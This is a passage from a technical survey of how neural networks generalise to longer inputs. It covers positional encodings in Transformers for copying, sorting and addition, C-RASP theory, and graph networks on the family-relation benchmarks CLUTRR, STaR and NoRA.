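The comparisons with other designs are also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues' baselines scored far below earlier results. Their Stack-RNN scored 42% on bracket arithmetic and their Transformer 49% on Even Pairs, while Delétang and colleagues reported 96.1% and 96.4% for the same designs on these tasks. These gaps suggest that differences in training account for part of the advantage.

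*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Transformer can recognise any context-free language without a stack if it repeats its layers a number of times proportional to $\log N$, where $N$ is the input length, and has on the order of $N^6$ blank padding symbols after the input as scratch space. For a string of 40 symbols, $N^6$ is about 4 billion. If each string has only one possible analysis, as in most programming languages, padding on the order of $N^3$ is enough, or about 64,000 symbols for the same string, but the network needs more loops.

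Their experiments used much less padding, in proportion to the length. Replacing a fixed number of layers with loops and padding raised the best accuracy of five runs from 68% to 72% on palindromes and from 83% to 87% on strings with two kinds of brackets. Loops alone made almost no difference on either. The largest gain, from 67% to 75%, came on Boolean formulas with the operator written after its arguments, such as "1 0 or". In theory, loops without padding suffice for this language, and padding added nothing in the experiments, but the trained network still got a quarter of the formulas wrong.

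## Copying, sorting and addition: how positional encoding decides what happens at new lengths

Positional encoding often determines whether a Transformer trained on short inputs still works on longer ones in tasks that depend on the order of the symbols, such as copying a string, adding two numbers or fetching an item from a given place. None of the positional encodings tested helped Transformers learn parity, a task in which order does not matter.

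### Four ways to handle position

The original Transformer used a sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed vector $p_i$ to the vector of the item at position $i$:

$$p_{i,2m} = \sin(i\,\theta_m), \qquad p_{i,2m+1} = \cos(i\,\theta_m), \qquad \theta_m = 10000^{-2m/d}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector and $m$ indexes its pairs of entries. The first pairs change quickly from one position to the next, and the last pairs change very slowly. The formula gives a vector for every position, however large. A learned absolute encoding instead treats the entries of $p_i$ as weights, so training adjusts only the vectors of positions that occur in the training data.

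Rotary encoding (RoPE), now the standard choice in large language models, adds nothing to the items. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to its position. For one pair with angle $\theta$,

$$R_i = \begin{pmatrix} \cos i\theta & -\sin i\theta \\ \sin i\theta & \cos i\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

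The absolute positions cancel, so the attention score depends only on the two items and the distance between them.

ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - r\,|i-j|$$

The designer sets the slope $r > 0$. If $r = 1$ and all items match equally well, an item one step back gets 37% as much weight as the current item, and an item two steps back gets 14%. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) treats ALiBi as one way to fill a table $B$ that a network can add to its attention scores. The language model T5 fills the same table with learned numbers, and long distances share a number.

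The fourth option is no positional encoding at all (NoPE). With causal attention, a Transformer can still recover the order, because each item sees a different number of earlier ones. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer can compute absolute positions and that later layers can then use distances between them. For example, if a head gives equal weight to every item it sees, including a start marker, the marker's weight is 1/2 at position 2, 1/3 at position 3 and so on, and the feed-forward network can compute the position from that weight. Positions far into a sequence are harder to distinguish, since 1/20 and 1/21 differ by only about 0.002.

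### Looking one step back

Suppose an attention head must output the second-to-last item in a sequence. If all training sequences have ten items, the query comes from position 10 and the answer is at position 9. "Take the item at position 9" and "take the item one step back" both fit the training data. At length 20 the answer is at position 19, so only the second rule gives the right output.

With a learned absolute encoding, training raises the score between the vectors for positions 10 and 9. It never updates the vectors for positions 19 and 20, so nothing makes the score between them high at length 20.

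With a relative encoding, the attention score depends on the distance between positions. Suppose training has raised the score to 5 for a distance of one and left it at 0 for all other distances. The correct item then gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+9) = 0.94$ at length 10 and $e^5/(e^5+19) = 0.89$ at length 20. The correct item has the largest weight at any length, but that weight shrinks as the sequence gets longer, to 0.60 at length 100.

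Rotary encoding (RoPE) uses many pairs of numbers with different angles, so that their scores peak together only at the intended distance. A single pair is not enough, because a cosine repeats. With an angle of 0.5 radians, for example, the score could be $5\cos(0.5(\delta - 1))$, where $\delta$ is the distance back. This is highest at $\delta = 1$, but it returns to 98% of its maximum at $\delta = 14$, a distance that never occurs among ten items.

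### The 2023 comparison

Before 2023, researchers mostly judged positional encodings by how well a language model predicted ordinary text. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead trained decoder-only Transformers with about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, among them copying, reversal, addition, sorting, parity, SCAN and PCFG. For the tasks they generated, they trained on inputs of length up to 20 and tested on lengths up to 40. They used three seeds and the same training settings for every encoding.

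All versions were nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, NoPE and T5's learned bias did best, ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding did poorly. RoPE's weak result was unexpected because it is in effect a relative encoding, and relative encodings had helped on tasks such as SCAN. The benefit of having the network write out intermediate steps depended on the task and on the format of the steps.

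The main result ranked the encodings, but even the best of them can perform badly. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) repeated six of the tasks in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*. On copying, the model with no positional encoding (NoPE) got only about 20% of strings right at 1.5 times the training length. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, Wang, Ji and colleagues found that NoPE generalises to longer inputs than the common explicit encodings do, but only up to a limit, which they link to attention spreading over irrelevant items.

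### Why a rotary rule carries over

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a network with one layer and one head on the one-step-back task, using sequences of 8 to 16 random items, and tested it on sequences of up to 48. Averaged over eight seeds, accuracy with RoPE fell gradually from 100% to 83% at length 48. With learned absolute positions, it dropped to about 7%, compared with 5% for guessing, as soon as the sequences were longer than in training.

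The rotary heads put their highest average weight at the right distance in every run and at every length. Accuracy declined because items competed with each other, as in the worked example. Singh and colleagues fitted the weight on the answer with the formula $1/(0.82 + 0.022(L-1))$, where $L$ is the length, which gives about 0.87 at length 16 and 0.54 at length 48. The heads with learned absolute positions kept attending to one fixed position inside the training range. After training, stretching the table of position vectors, reusing its last entry and rescaling the positions all failed to repair these heads.

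If untrained positions are the cause, training on a wider range of positions should help. Shimizu and colleagues do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each item during training, sorting the numbers, and multiplying them by 1,000 to get the positions. At test time they space the items evenly over the same range, so no input, however long, has a position outside it. A Transformer with sinusoidal encoding then copied about 80% of strings correctly when inputs were twice as long as those in training. RoPE averaged 83.7% on the longer copying inputs. When they drew the training positions from a bell-shaped distribution but kept the even spacing at test time, RoPE's accuracy fell to 0%. It recovered to 81.9% once the test positions followed the same distribution, so the gain depends on a match between training and test positions. Accuracy still declines as inputs get longer.

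The sinusoidal encoding is defined at every position, so it fails for a different reason. The dot product of two sinusoidal vectors depends only on their distance, so some setting of the weights attends one step back at any length. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) proves that such settings exist for every fixed distance. However, training on short sequences does not produce them. The paper's one-layer network, trained on lengths up to 20, found the item three steps back in only 22% of cases at length 60.

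### Different tasks favour different encodings

Han and colleagues compared five positional encodings on tasks where the answer is at a fixed distance from the query, at a fixed position such as the start, or at a distance that grows with the length of the input. The table gives mean accuracy at length 60 over five seeds, in percent. With 12 symbols, guessing gives about 8%.

| Task | Encoding | One layer, one head | Two layers, four heads |
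|---|---|---|---|
| Item one step back | RoPE | 87 | 85 |
| Item one step back | Learned absolute | 8 | 8 |
| Item one step back | ALiBi | 18 | 100 |
| Item five steps back | RoPE | 100 | 97 |
| First item | Learned absolute | 100 | 100 |
| First item | Sinusoidal | 87 | 92 |
| First item | ALiBi | 15 | 100 |
| First item | NoPE | 16 | 100 |
| Copying | RoPE | 10 | 14 |

RoPE does well at looking back a fixed distance, but the first item gets further away as the sequence grows. On the task of looking up the first item, a one-layer network with RoPE already fell to 13% at length 30. Learned absolute encoding, which does worst at looking one step back, is perfect on this task because its vector for position 1 is the same at every length.

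ALiBi's position scores fall in a straight line with distance, so they are highest at the item itself, never one or two steps back. To attend to those earlier positions, a single ALiBi head must therefore also use the items' content. Singh and colleagues' one-layer network did this for one step back, with about 97% accuracy, but scored only 11–13% for two steps back. Han and colleagues' one-layer network failed even at one step, and the two papers do not resolve why. With more layers and heads, content and the preference for recent items were enough for ALiBi and NoPE to score perfectly on the tasks shown.

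Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, varied the distance but kept the input length fixed at 256 symbols. They trained eight-layer Transformers to repeat a group of ten symbols after a delay of between 15 and 25. At other delays, NoPE did best, ALiBi came second and RoPE came last. Every position had occurred in training, so unseen positions cannot explain RoPE's failure. A rule such as "look 20 steps back" carries over to longer inputs but fails when the answer is 40 steps back.

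Most of the disagreement between the studies comes from whether the distance the model must attend over changes between training and testing. RoPE does best when that distance stays the same, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Kazemnejad and colleagues found it weak in copying and addition, where longer inputs also mean longer distances.

### Copying

To copy a string of $n$ items placed directly before the copy, a network has to look back about $n$ steps. Copying 40 items therefore requires looking back farther than it ever had to in training on strings of at most 20 items. Han and colleagues prove that a single head cannot keep copying correctly as strings grow if its position scores depend only on distance and have a single highest peak.

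The network can get around this by using content, finding the item it has just copied in the original string and outputting the one after it. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) report in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that, in earlier experiments, Transformers copied longer strings when no item repeated and failed when items did. Items repeat constantly in a string of zeros and ones. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that no one-layer Transformer with RoPE, ALiBi or NoPE can copy all binary strings of up to five symbols. Two layers with RoPE can, which leaves training as the remaining obstacle. The first layer can build position features that the second uses to line up the copy with the original.

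A movable memory head avoids the problem of growing distances. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, tested two networks that write to a row of memory cells and can shift their reading and writing heads by one cell at each step. The original version can also jump to a cell with matching contents, while the faster one can only shift. Shifting is enough for copying, because the next item can always be one cell away from the reading head, however long the string is. They trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested on 41 to 120, counting only completely correct outputs. The table gives the best percentage from ten runs. For the Transformer, this is also the best result across four positional encodings, including NoPE, ALiBi and RoPE.

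| Task | LSTM | Transformer | Memory networks (both versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 14 | 21 | 100 |
| String duplication | 9 | 65 | 100 |
| Binary addition | 12 | 22 | 100 |

Across all six tasks, the original memory network was perfect in 35% of runs and the faster one in 55%, so training does not always find the solution even with this design. The LSTM scored only 9% on parity, which it usually learns easily. Here it had to read the whole input before writing every running total, a format that also hurt its performance in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments.

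### Two ways to sort

A sorted list does not depend on the order of the input, so a Transformer can sort without positional encoding. Even then, networks with the same architecture and training data can differ at new lengths. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer and no positional encoding to sort 16 different numbers. Every network reached 100% accuracy at length 16. Switching off the second attention layer left accuracy at 100% in some networks and reduced it to almost 0% in the rest.

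Only the networks that used both attention layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly. To write the next number, a network has to find the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. Networks that relied on one layer spread their attention over about 3.6 candidates and chose among them in later calculations, while those that used both attended to about 1.5. When a network uses both, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number, and the second then searches only below it.

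Longer lists make it harder to find the next number in sorted order because the numbers lie closer together. If 32 numbers come from the range 1 to 512, neighbours in the sorted list are about 16 apart on average. With 256 numbers, they are about 2 apart. Lists of consecutive numbers are rare at length 16, so a network can finish training without learning to sort them and still score 100%. One-layer networks fail on them even at short lengths.

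The initial weights determine which algorithm a network learns, and Gatmiry and colleagues could steer this by changing the scale of those weights in each layer. On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, networks that relied on one attention layer generalised better than networks that used both.

### Encodings designed for addition

In an addition problem, the digits that must be added together are far apart in the sequence. In the example 384 + 057 = 441, the answer is written units first (144), so that each carry is known before it is needed. The coupled positions in the last row are explained below.

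| Symbol | 3 | 8 | 4 | + | 0 | 5 | 7 | = | 1 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Coupled position | 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A Transformer predicts each symbol from the position just before it. Suppose it adds two three-digit numbers, the first ending in 4 and the second in 7, and writes the answer with the units digit first. To write the units digit, it must attend to the 4 and the 7, which are 5 and 1 positions back. For the tens digit the distances are 7 and 3, and for the hundreds digit they are 9 and 5. With $n$-digit numbers the longest distance is $3n$, so it grows from 60 to 120 when the numbers grow from 20 digits to 40.

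Position coupling, which Hanseul Cho and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives digits with the same place value the same position number, as in the last row of the table. The next two digits to add always have a position number one higher than the current symbol's. The two digits with the same number as the current symbol determine whether to carry, unless they add up to 9. In that case, there is a carry only if the digit just written is 0, which means that a carry came in. The relevant distances, which used to grow with the length of the numbers, are now fixed at zero and one. Abacus embeddings, from Sean McLeish and colleagues in the same year, similarly number each digit by its place within its own number, with all numbers written units first.

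Both methods require a designer who knows which symbols belong together and can fix the format of the input. They also need trained vectors for positions beyond the length of the training numbers, so the count starts at a random value during training. Reversing a string needs a different numbering from addition. These encodings put part of the addition algorithm into the input, much as a graph neural network is given the edges of its graph. A Transformer that uses them to add longer numbers has therefore solved an easier problem than one that has to find the matching digits itself.

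### Programs that work at every length

A more general approach asks in advance which tasks a Transformer can extend to longer inputs. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that these are the tasks with a short program in RASP-L, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a Transformer. C-RASP is a related language with a more exact connection to Transformers. As *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* explains, its only way of moving information between positions is to count how many positions so far have some property $P$:

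$$C(i) = \#\{\, j \le i : P(j) \,\}$$

Everything else happens at one position, for example comparing two counts. The following program checks whether round brackets match:

- $O(i)$ counts the opening brackets up to position $i$, and $S(i)$ counts the closing ones.
- $V(i)$ is true if $O(i) < S(i)$, which means that a bracket has closed before it opened.
- The string is correct if, at its end, $O = S$ and $V$ has never been true.

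For "(())" the two counts are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2, so the string passes. For "())(" they are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 2, 2. The totals agree, but $V$ is true at the third position.

The program does not use the length of the string, so it works at any length. A Transformer can run it with heads that give all earlier positions the same weight. Such a head returns the fraction $O(i)/i$ instead of the count. This averaging makes a running sum fail at new lengths, but comparing $O(i)/i$ with $S(i)/i$ gives the same answer as comparing the counts.

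Xinting Huang and colleagues partly proved the conjecture in 2025. They assume an ideal learner that picks the simplest Transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. For tasks that C-RASP can express, this learner is correct at every length once the training inputs are long enough. Different positional encodings correspond to different versions of C-RASP, because position information makes extra operations available. Real training adjusts weights step by step and may not find the simplest solution, as the two sorting algorithms show.

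The proof also does not establish how long the training inputs must be. Izzo and colleagues give the first upper limits on this length. For a one-layer model, one term of the limit grows with the sixth power of the number of different symbols, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies that term by 64. Actual networks may need much shorter inputs. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) also consider how many examples are needed, for Transformers without positional encoding. If the training strings are only just long enough to reveal the rule, the informative ones are extremely rare, and using longer strings can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed.

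### Seven theories against sixteen tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compared the predictions of C-RASP and six other theories with trained networks. The length-generalisation experiment used training sizes from 8 to 32 and test sizes up to 256. Each task had 135 runs, covering nine positional encodings, three model sizes and five seeds. A task counted as solved if at least one run scored above 90% at every test size, after correction for guessing. The table shows how many of the 16 outcomes each theory predicted.

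| Theory | What it assumes about a Transformer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | Each head attends to one earlier position | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Heads attend to one position; circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a fixed number of layers can do the same work | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits, with gates that can also check whether a count exceeds a threshold | 8 of 16 |
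| C-RASP | Heads count over earlier positions | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | Positions exchange limited messages and can compute anything locally | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Only a little information passes from an earlier part of the input to a later one | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if changing almost any input bit changes the answer | 5 of 6 |

The Transformers failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right on 10. Only C-RASP did better on the full set, correctly predicting five of the six successes and eight of the ten failures. Sensitivity applies to only six of the tasks. It was wrong on one, binary addition, where it gives no reason to expect failure but every network failed.

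Two of C-RASP's three errors concern brackets with limited depth. C-RASP has a program for these languages and so predicts generalisation, but the networks learned them at every training length and failed at longer ones. The third error was to predict failure on one-hop induction, in which the network finds an earlier copy of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. C-RASP has no program for this task because its heads cannot attend according to content. Real attention can, and 5 of the 27 combinations of encoding and size generalised. Some correct predictions may also rest on the wrong reason. C-RASP predicts failure on parity because it cannot express the task, but the networks could not even fit their parity training data, which suggests that training itself was the obstacle.

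No encoding generalised on every task. Sinusoidal encodings generalised when the task was to fetch an item by its number from a limited range, and relative encodings generalised on one-hop induction. On round brackets of unlimited depth, only models with no positional encoding (NoPE) and a start marker succeeded, in one of five seeds at one model size.

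## Family relations: CLUTRR and its successors

Relations between people, places or periods of time form a graph, whereas the inputs in the tasks so far were strings of symbols. A network often has to combine several relations to infer one that the input does not state. On long chains of relations, plain graph neural networks score lower than an LSTM that processes the chain as a sequence, even though they seem well suited to the task because message passing follows the edges.

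### Joining relations in sequence or in parallel

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of this kind. Each of its short stories states some relations between members of a family, and the network must name one that the story leaves out, choosing from 22 labels such as "niece" or "father-in-law". Training stories contain chains of two to four relations, or two to three in a harder version, while test stories contain chains of up to ten. Random placeholders replace the names, so a name gives no hint of the answer.

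*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) includes a story with five relations. Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. The task is to work out how Juan is related to Kenneth. The chain from Kenneth to Juan is wife, son, son, brother, brother. Working from the left, Gregory is Kenneth's son because he is the son of Kenneth's wife. Jim is therefore Kenneth's grandson, and so are Jim's brother Adrian and Adrian's brother Juan. Combining the relations takes four joins, one fewer than the number of relations.

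The joins do not have to happen one after another. If neighbouring relations combine in pairs, as in the tree-shaped network that learned parity, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Relations left in the chain |
|---|---|
| Start | wife, son, son, brother, brother |
| 1 | son, son, brother |
| 2 | grandson, brother |
| 3 | grandson |

A chain of ten relations shrinks to five, three, two and then one, so four rounds do the work of nine joins in sequence.

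The order of the joins also determines which relations a network has to know. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) gives the example of the chain father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother. Joining from the left gives "grandfather", then "great-uncle", then the great-uncle's daughter, a kind of cousin that may never have occurred in training. A network that first joins everything after the initial "father" gets "aunt", then combines the two into "great-aunt".

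### The same story as text, graph or table

Sinha and colleagues collected 6,016 paraphrases from crowd workers and combined them into stories that describe the chains. They kept 20% of the paraphrases for testing. Crowd workers with limited time solved fewer than half of the stories with four to six relations, while trained people with unlimited time solved all of them.

The CLUTRR paper compared networks that read the text, including LSTMs and the pretrained Transformer BERT, with a graph attention network that received the relations directly as a labelled graph. After training on stories with two or three relations, the graph network got 100% of new stories of the same lengths right. The best text reader, an LSTM on top of BERT, got 67%, and an LSTM with attention got 58%. Every network's accuracy fell steadily on longer chains of relations.

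Most of this gap came from the input format. When Sinha and colleagues used the same paraphrases in training and testing, the text readers became competitive with the graph network. A further experiment added irrelevant or redundant facts to the stories. The LSTM with attention averaged 47% with the crowd workers' wording and 83% with simple fixed sentences, while the graph network averaged 82% in both cases. The two BERT-based readers gained less, reaching about 60%.

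When the graph network was trained on stories without additional facts, its accuracy dropped from 100% to 24% on test stories that contained a second route between the two people. It performed only three rounds of message passing, so no person's state could contain information from more than three relations away. This may explain part of its decline on long chains.

*Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation* (Cagiano, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) encodes each CLUTRR chain, without its story text, as a table row in two different ways and gives the rows to three standard classifiers. One encoding has a column for the relation at each position. The other lists only the length of the chain and how often each relation occurs, so it loses the order. The accompanying table shows accuracy in percent on chains of four to ten relations after training on chains of two and three.

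| Classifier | Relation at each position | Relation counts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15.6 | 42.9 |
| CatBoost, which uses decision trees | 10.9 | 27.2 |
| TabPFN-3, a network pretrained for tables | 10.3 | 28.9 |

Classifiers given counts of relations did better than those given their positions, although some chains with different answers have the same counts. With positions, the classifiers fit the short chains almost perfectly, but they learned a shortcut, predicting from the first three relations. The columns for later positions are always empty in training, and blanking them at test time barely changed the predictions. Adding chains of four relations to training raised accuracy by 37 to 76 points at length four, but by at most about 3 points at lengths five to ten. Learned absolute positions in Transformers fail for a similar reason.

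The GRU, a recurrent network, averaged 70.5% on these longer chains, falling from 90% at length four to 53% at length ten. On GraphLog, a benchmark with 57 sets of artificial relations and rules, only logistic regression still did better with counts. CatBoost did better with positions by 16 points, and TabPFN-3 by 8.

### The Edge Transformer

An ordinary Transformer has one vector for each item. To record that Stella is Kenneth's wife, it has to store both the relation and Stella's identity in Kenneth's vector. Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, suspected that storing both in one vector makes systematic generalisation harder. Their network instead keeps a vector $x_{ij}$, known as a pair state, for every ordered pair of items. On CLUTRR, $x_{ij}$ starts as a vector for the stated relation between persons $i$ and $j$, or for "no stated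 relation".

Each layer updates the pair $(i, j)$ through every possible third person $l$:

$$\alpha_{ilj} = \frac{\exp(W_Q x_{il} \cdot W_K x_{lj} / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l'} \exp(W_Q x_{il'} \cdot W_K x_{l'j} / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad a_{ij} = W_O \sum_l \alpha_{ilj} \,(V_1 x_{il} \odot V_2 x_{lj})$$

To update the pair (Kenneth, Gregory), the layer compares a query from the pair (Kenneth, $l$) with a key from the pair ($l$, Gregory) for each person $l$. Stella is the only person for whom both pairs have a stated relation, so training can teach the network to give her most of the weight. The layer then multiplies a vector for "wife" and a vector for "son" entry by entry, so the result depends on both relations. After adding this result to the pair's old state and applying a feed-forward network, the layer can store "son" for (Kenneth, Gregory).

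In the same layer, the network can combine "son" and "brother" through Jim to update the pair Gregory and Adrian. The next layer can join the two results through Gregory to infer that Adrian is Kenneth's grandson. Successive layers can carry out the parallel rounds described above, joining relations in any order. The eight layers share their weights. The drawback is that computation grows with the cube of the number of items. A story with ten relations has 11 people and 1,331 combinations of $i$, $l$ and $j$, while an input of 100 items has a million. FloydNet, a network for graph algorithms, also updates pairs through a third item.

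Over ten runs, an Edge Transformer trained on chains of up to four relations averaged 98.1% at length six and 92.1% at length ten. When trained only on chains of two and three relations, it averaged 82.0% and 58.1% at the same lengths. Bergen and colleagues then changed one part of the network at a time. When the combined vector used only the pair $(i, l)$, without $(l, j)$, accuracy at length ten fell from 92.1% to 75.2%, and from 58.1% to 30.7% with the shorter training chains. Giving each layer its own weights changed these scores by less than three points. The gain on CLUTRR therefore depends on combining two adjacent relations, and weight sharing contributes little.

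On COGS, the Edge Transformer scored 87.4% when it wrote the meaning of a sentence as a graph, compared with 78.4% for a Universal Transformer with the same output format. Versions without the two-relation product or with separate weights for each layer scored between 86% and 88%, so neither the product nor weight sharing explains the gain. On a version of CFQ in which the network marks the grammatical links between words, the Edge Transformer reached 89.1% on one of the hard splits and the Universal Transformer 59.4%. Without weight sharing, the Edge Transformer's accuracy there fell to 37.2%. On CFQ's original task of writing database queries, the Edge Transformer averaged only 24.7% over the hard splits, compared with 21.3% for the Universal Transformer.

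Ordinary Transformers could also join relations in successive layers. To test whether they use more layers for longer chains, Curth and colleagues asked pretrained language models with up to 14 billion weights for one-word answers and decoded a prediction from each layer as if it were the last. In several of the largest models, the correct answer appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little such difference and got few answers right. After further training on the task, GPT-2 and Pythia models showed the difference between short and long chains more clearly, especially when the training did not have to preserve their general language abilities.

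### Why ordinary graph networks fail on long chains

Khalid and Schockaert collect results for many networks on CLUTRR. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over several runs. The recurrent networks read one path between the two people as a sequence, while the other networks receive the graph. R5, a program that learns explicit rules, picks a path from the graph.

| Network | Trained on 2–4 relations, tested on 6 | Trained on 2–4, tested on 10 | Trained on 2–3, tested on 6 | Trained on 2–3, tested on 10 |
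|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution | 79 | 41 | 53 | 39 |
| R-GCN, graph convolution with weights for each relation | 82 | 45 | 52 | 38 |
| NBFNet, which computes states relative to one person | 68 | 53 | 39 | 31 |
| Graph attention | 85 | 68 | 54 | 45 |
| Simple RNN | 87 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| LSTM | 95 | 78 | 88 | 75 |
| Edge Transformer | 98 | 92 | 78 | 55 |
| EpiGNN | 99 | 98 | 94 | 85 |
| R5 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |

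In the harder version, where training chains have only two or three relations, the LSTM did better than the Edge Transformer on chains of ten. The comparison is imperfect. The Edge Transformer had a larger training set, but the LSTM had an easier input because it received only the path, already in order.

The graph networks could represent the solution but failed to learn it. Khalid and Schockaert give several reasons. A node's state mixes information from all the paths that pass through it. Message passing that starts from one person has to join relations in order, which can produce intermediate relations that never occurred in training. Finally, an ordinary graph network doesn't require the result of a join to be another relation. Its vectors can take any values, so after eight or nine joins they may be unlike any that arose in training. The parity solution for an RNN avoids this problem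 because its running total is always 0 or 1.

### EpiGNN and relations with several possible answers

EpiGNN, Khalid and Schockaert's own network, restricts what a state can contain. It starts from one of the two people in the question, the head. Each other person's state is a list of $n$ probabilities, one for each basic relation that the head might have to that person. The relation "same person" has probability 1 for the head at the start, and everyone else starts with equal probabilities. Each stated relation $r$ also has a learned list of probabilities. A message from person $f$ along that relation is

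$$\phi(f, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_i\, r_j\, a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is a learned list of probabilities for the result of joining basic relation $i$ with basic relation $j$. If $f$ is certainly the head's father and $r$ certainly means "brother", the message is simply the entry for "father's brother", which should say "uncle". The result always adds up to 1 again, however long the chain is.

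The network then merges the messages that reach a person by taking their entry-by-entry minimum or product, and rescales the result to add up to 1. Suppose one path gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three relations and another gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The minimum is 0, 0.5 and 0, which rescales to 0, 1 and 0, so only the relation that both paths allow remains. An average would give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and keep all three. The network also runs backwards from the other person and combines both passes at the people in between, so it doesn't have to combine all the relations from left to right.

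EpiGNN's design imitates the algebraic closure algorithm, which keeps a set of possible relations for every pair of items and repeatedly removes those ruled out by the pair's relations to a third item. Matching a network's steps to an algorithm's in this way is called algorithmic alignment. Like the algorithm, the Edge Transformer keeps a state for every pair. EpiGNN keeps only the relations to one starting person, which saves memory but can make it miss some conclusions.

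Khalid and Schockaert tested this on two new benchmarks, together called STaR. One uses RCC-8, a system of eight relations between regions in space, and the other uses Allen's interval algebra, which has 13 relations between periods of time. A single path often leaves several answers possible. For example, if region A touches B from outside and B lies in the interior of C, then A either partly overlaps C or lies inside it. A second path might show that A contains a region D that partly overlaps C, which means that A either partly overlaps C or contains it. Only partial overlap fits both paths. The networks were trained on up to three short paths and tested on up to three paths of nine relations each.

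R5 and similar methods, which rely on a single path, failed on these benchmarks. EpiGNN with the minimum did best, averaging 96% across all sizes of the spatial task and 80% on the largest graphs. The Edge Transformer came close but did worse on the largest graphs. When Khalid and Schockaert removed the requirement that states be probabilities, EpiGNN's average on the spatial task fell to 38%. Replacing the join formula with a more general network lowered it to 13%, about what random guessing among eight relations would give. On CLUTRR, the same changes lowered the average from 99% to 36% and 29% respectively. These drops within a single design are stronger evidence that architecture matters than a comparison between different networks would be.

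However, choosing the aggregation required knowledge of the task. The product worked better on CLUTRR and the minimum worked better on STaR. Khalid and Schockaert found that the network could not learn a suitable aggregation from the training or validation data.

### When no path gives the answer: NoRA

In both CLUTRR and STaR, the paths between two items contain everything needed to relate them. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, October 2025) introduced NoRA, a benchmark that breaks this assumption. It tests whether the specialised networks did well because their design matched the earlier benchmarks.

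In one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. In this artificial world, schoolmates are underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The relations on the path from Mary through John to Rome are not enough to infer this, because an adult child could live elsewhere. The inference also requires the edge from John to Eve, who is on no path between Mary and Rome. Das and colleagues call such edges off-path edges.

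NoRA has two other new features. Two people can have several relations at once, such as brother and schoolmate, and an answer is correct only if it contains exactly the right ones. Some facts are also ambiguous, so a story may say that Bob lives in either Paris or Rome, and the network has to rule out one of them. Colleagues live in the same place, so if Mary lives in Rome and Bob is her colleague, he must live there too.

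The training problems involve at most six inference steps in a row and at most two off-path edges. Each test set goes beyond these limits in one respect. "Backtracking" problems need more than 1.5 inference steps per person or place involved, whereas following a single path needs fewer than one. The table gives accuracy in percent on problems without ambiguity. For networks with two versions, it shows the one that scored higher on problems like those in training, or both if they tied.

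| Network | Like the training problems | More than six steps deep | More backtracking | Three or more off-path edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer, one relation per pair | 80.0 | 82.2 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Edge Transformer, several relations per pair | 80.0 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Relation-aware Transformer | 82.7 | 76.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| NBFNet | 67.9 | 76.4 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| R-GCN | 57.9 | 74.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
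| EpiGNN | 53.9 | 71.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The relation-aware Transformer adds the relation labels to ordinary attention. All the networks almost completely failed on backtracking and off-path problems. The high scores on deep problems are misleading, because random sampling rarely produces problems that are hard in several ways at once. When Das and colleagues held the other kinds of difficulty constant, the Edge Transformer with several relations per pair dropped from more than 80% accuracy at a depth of four steps to 20–60% at six.

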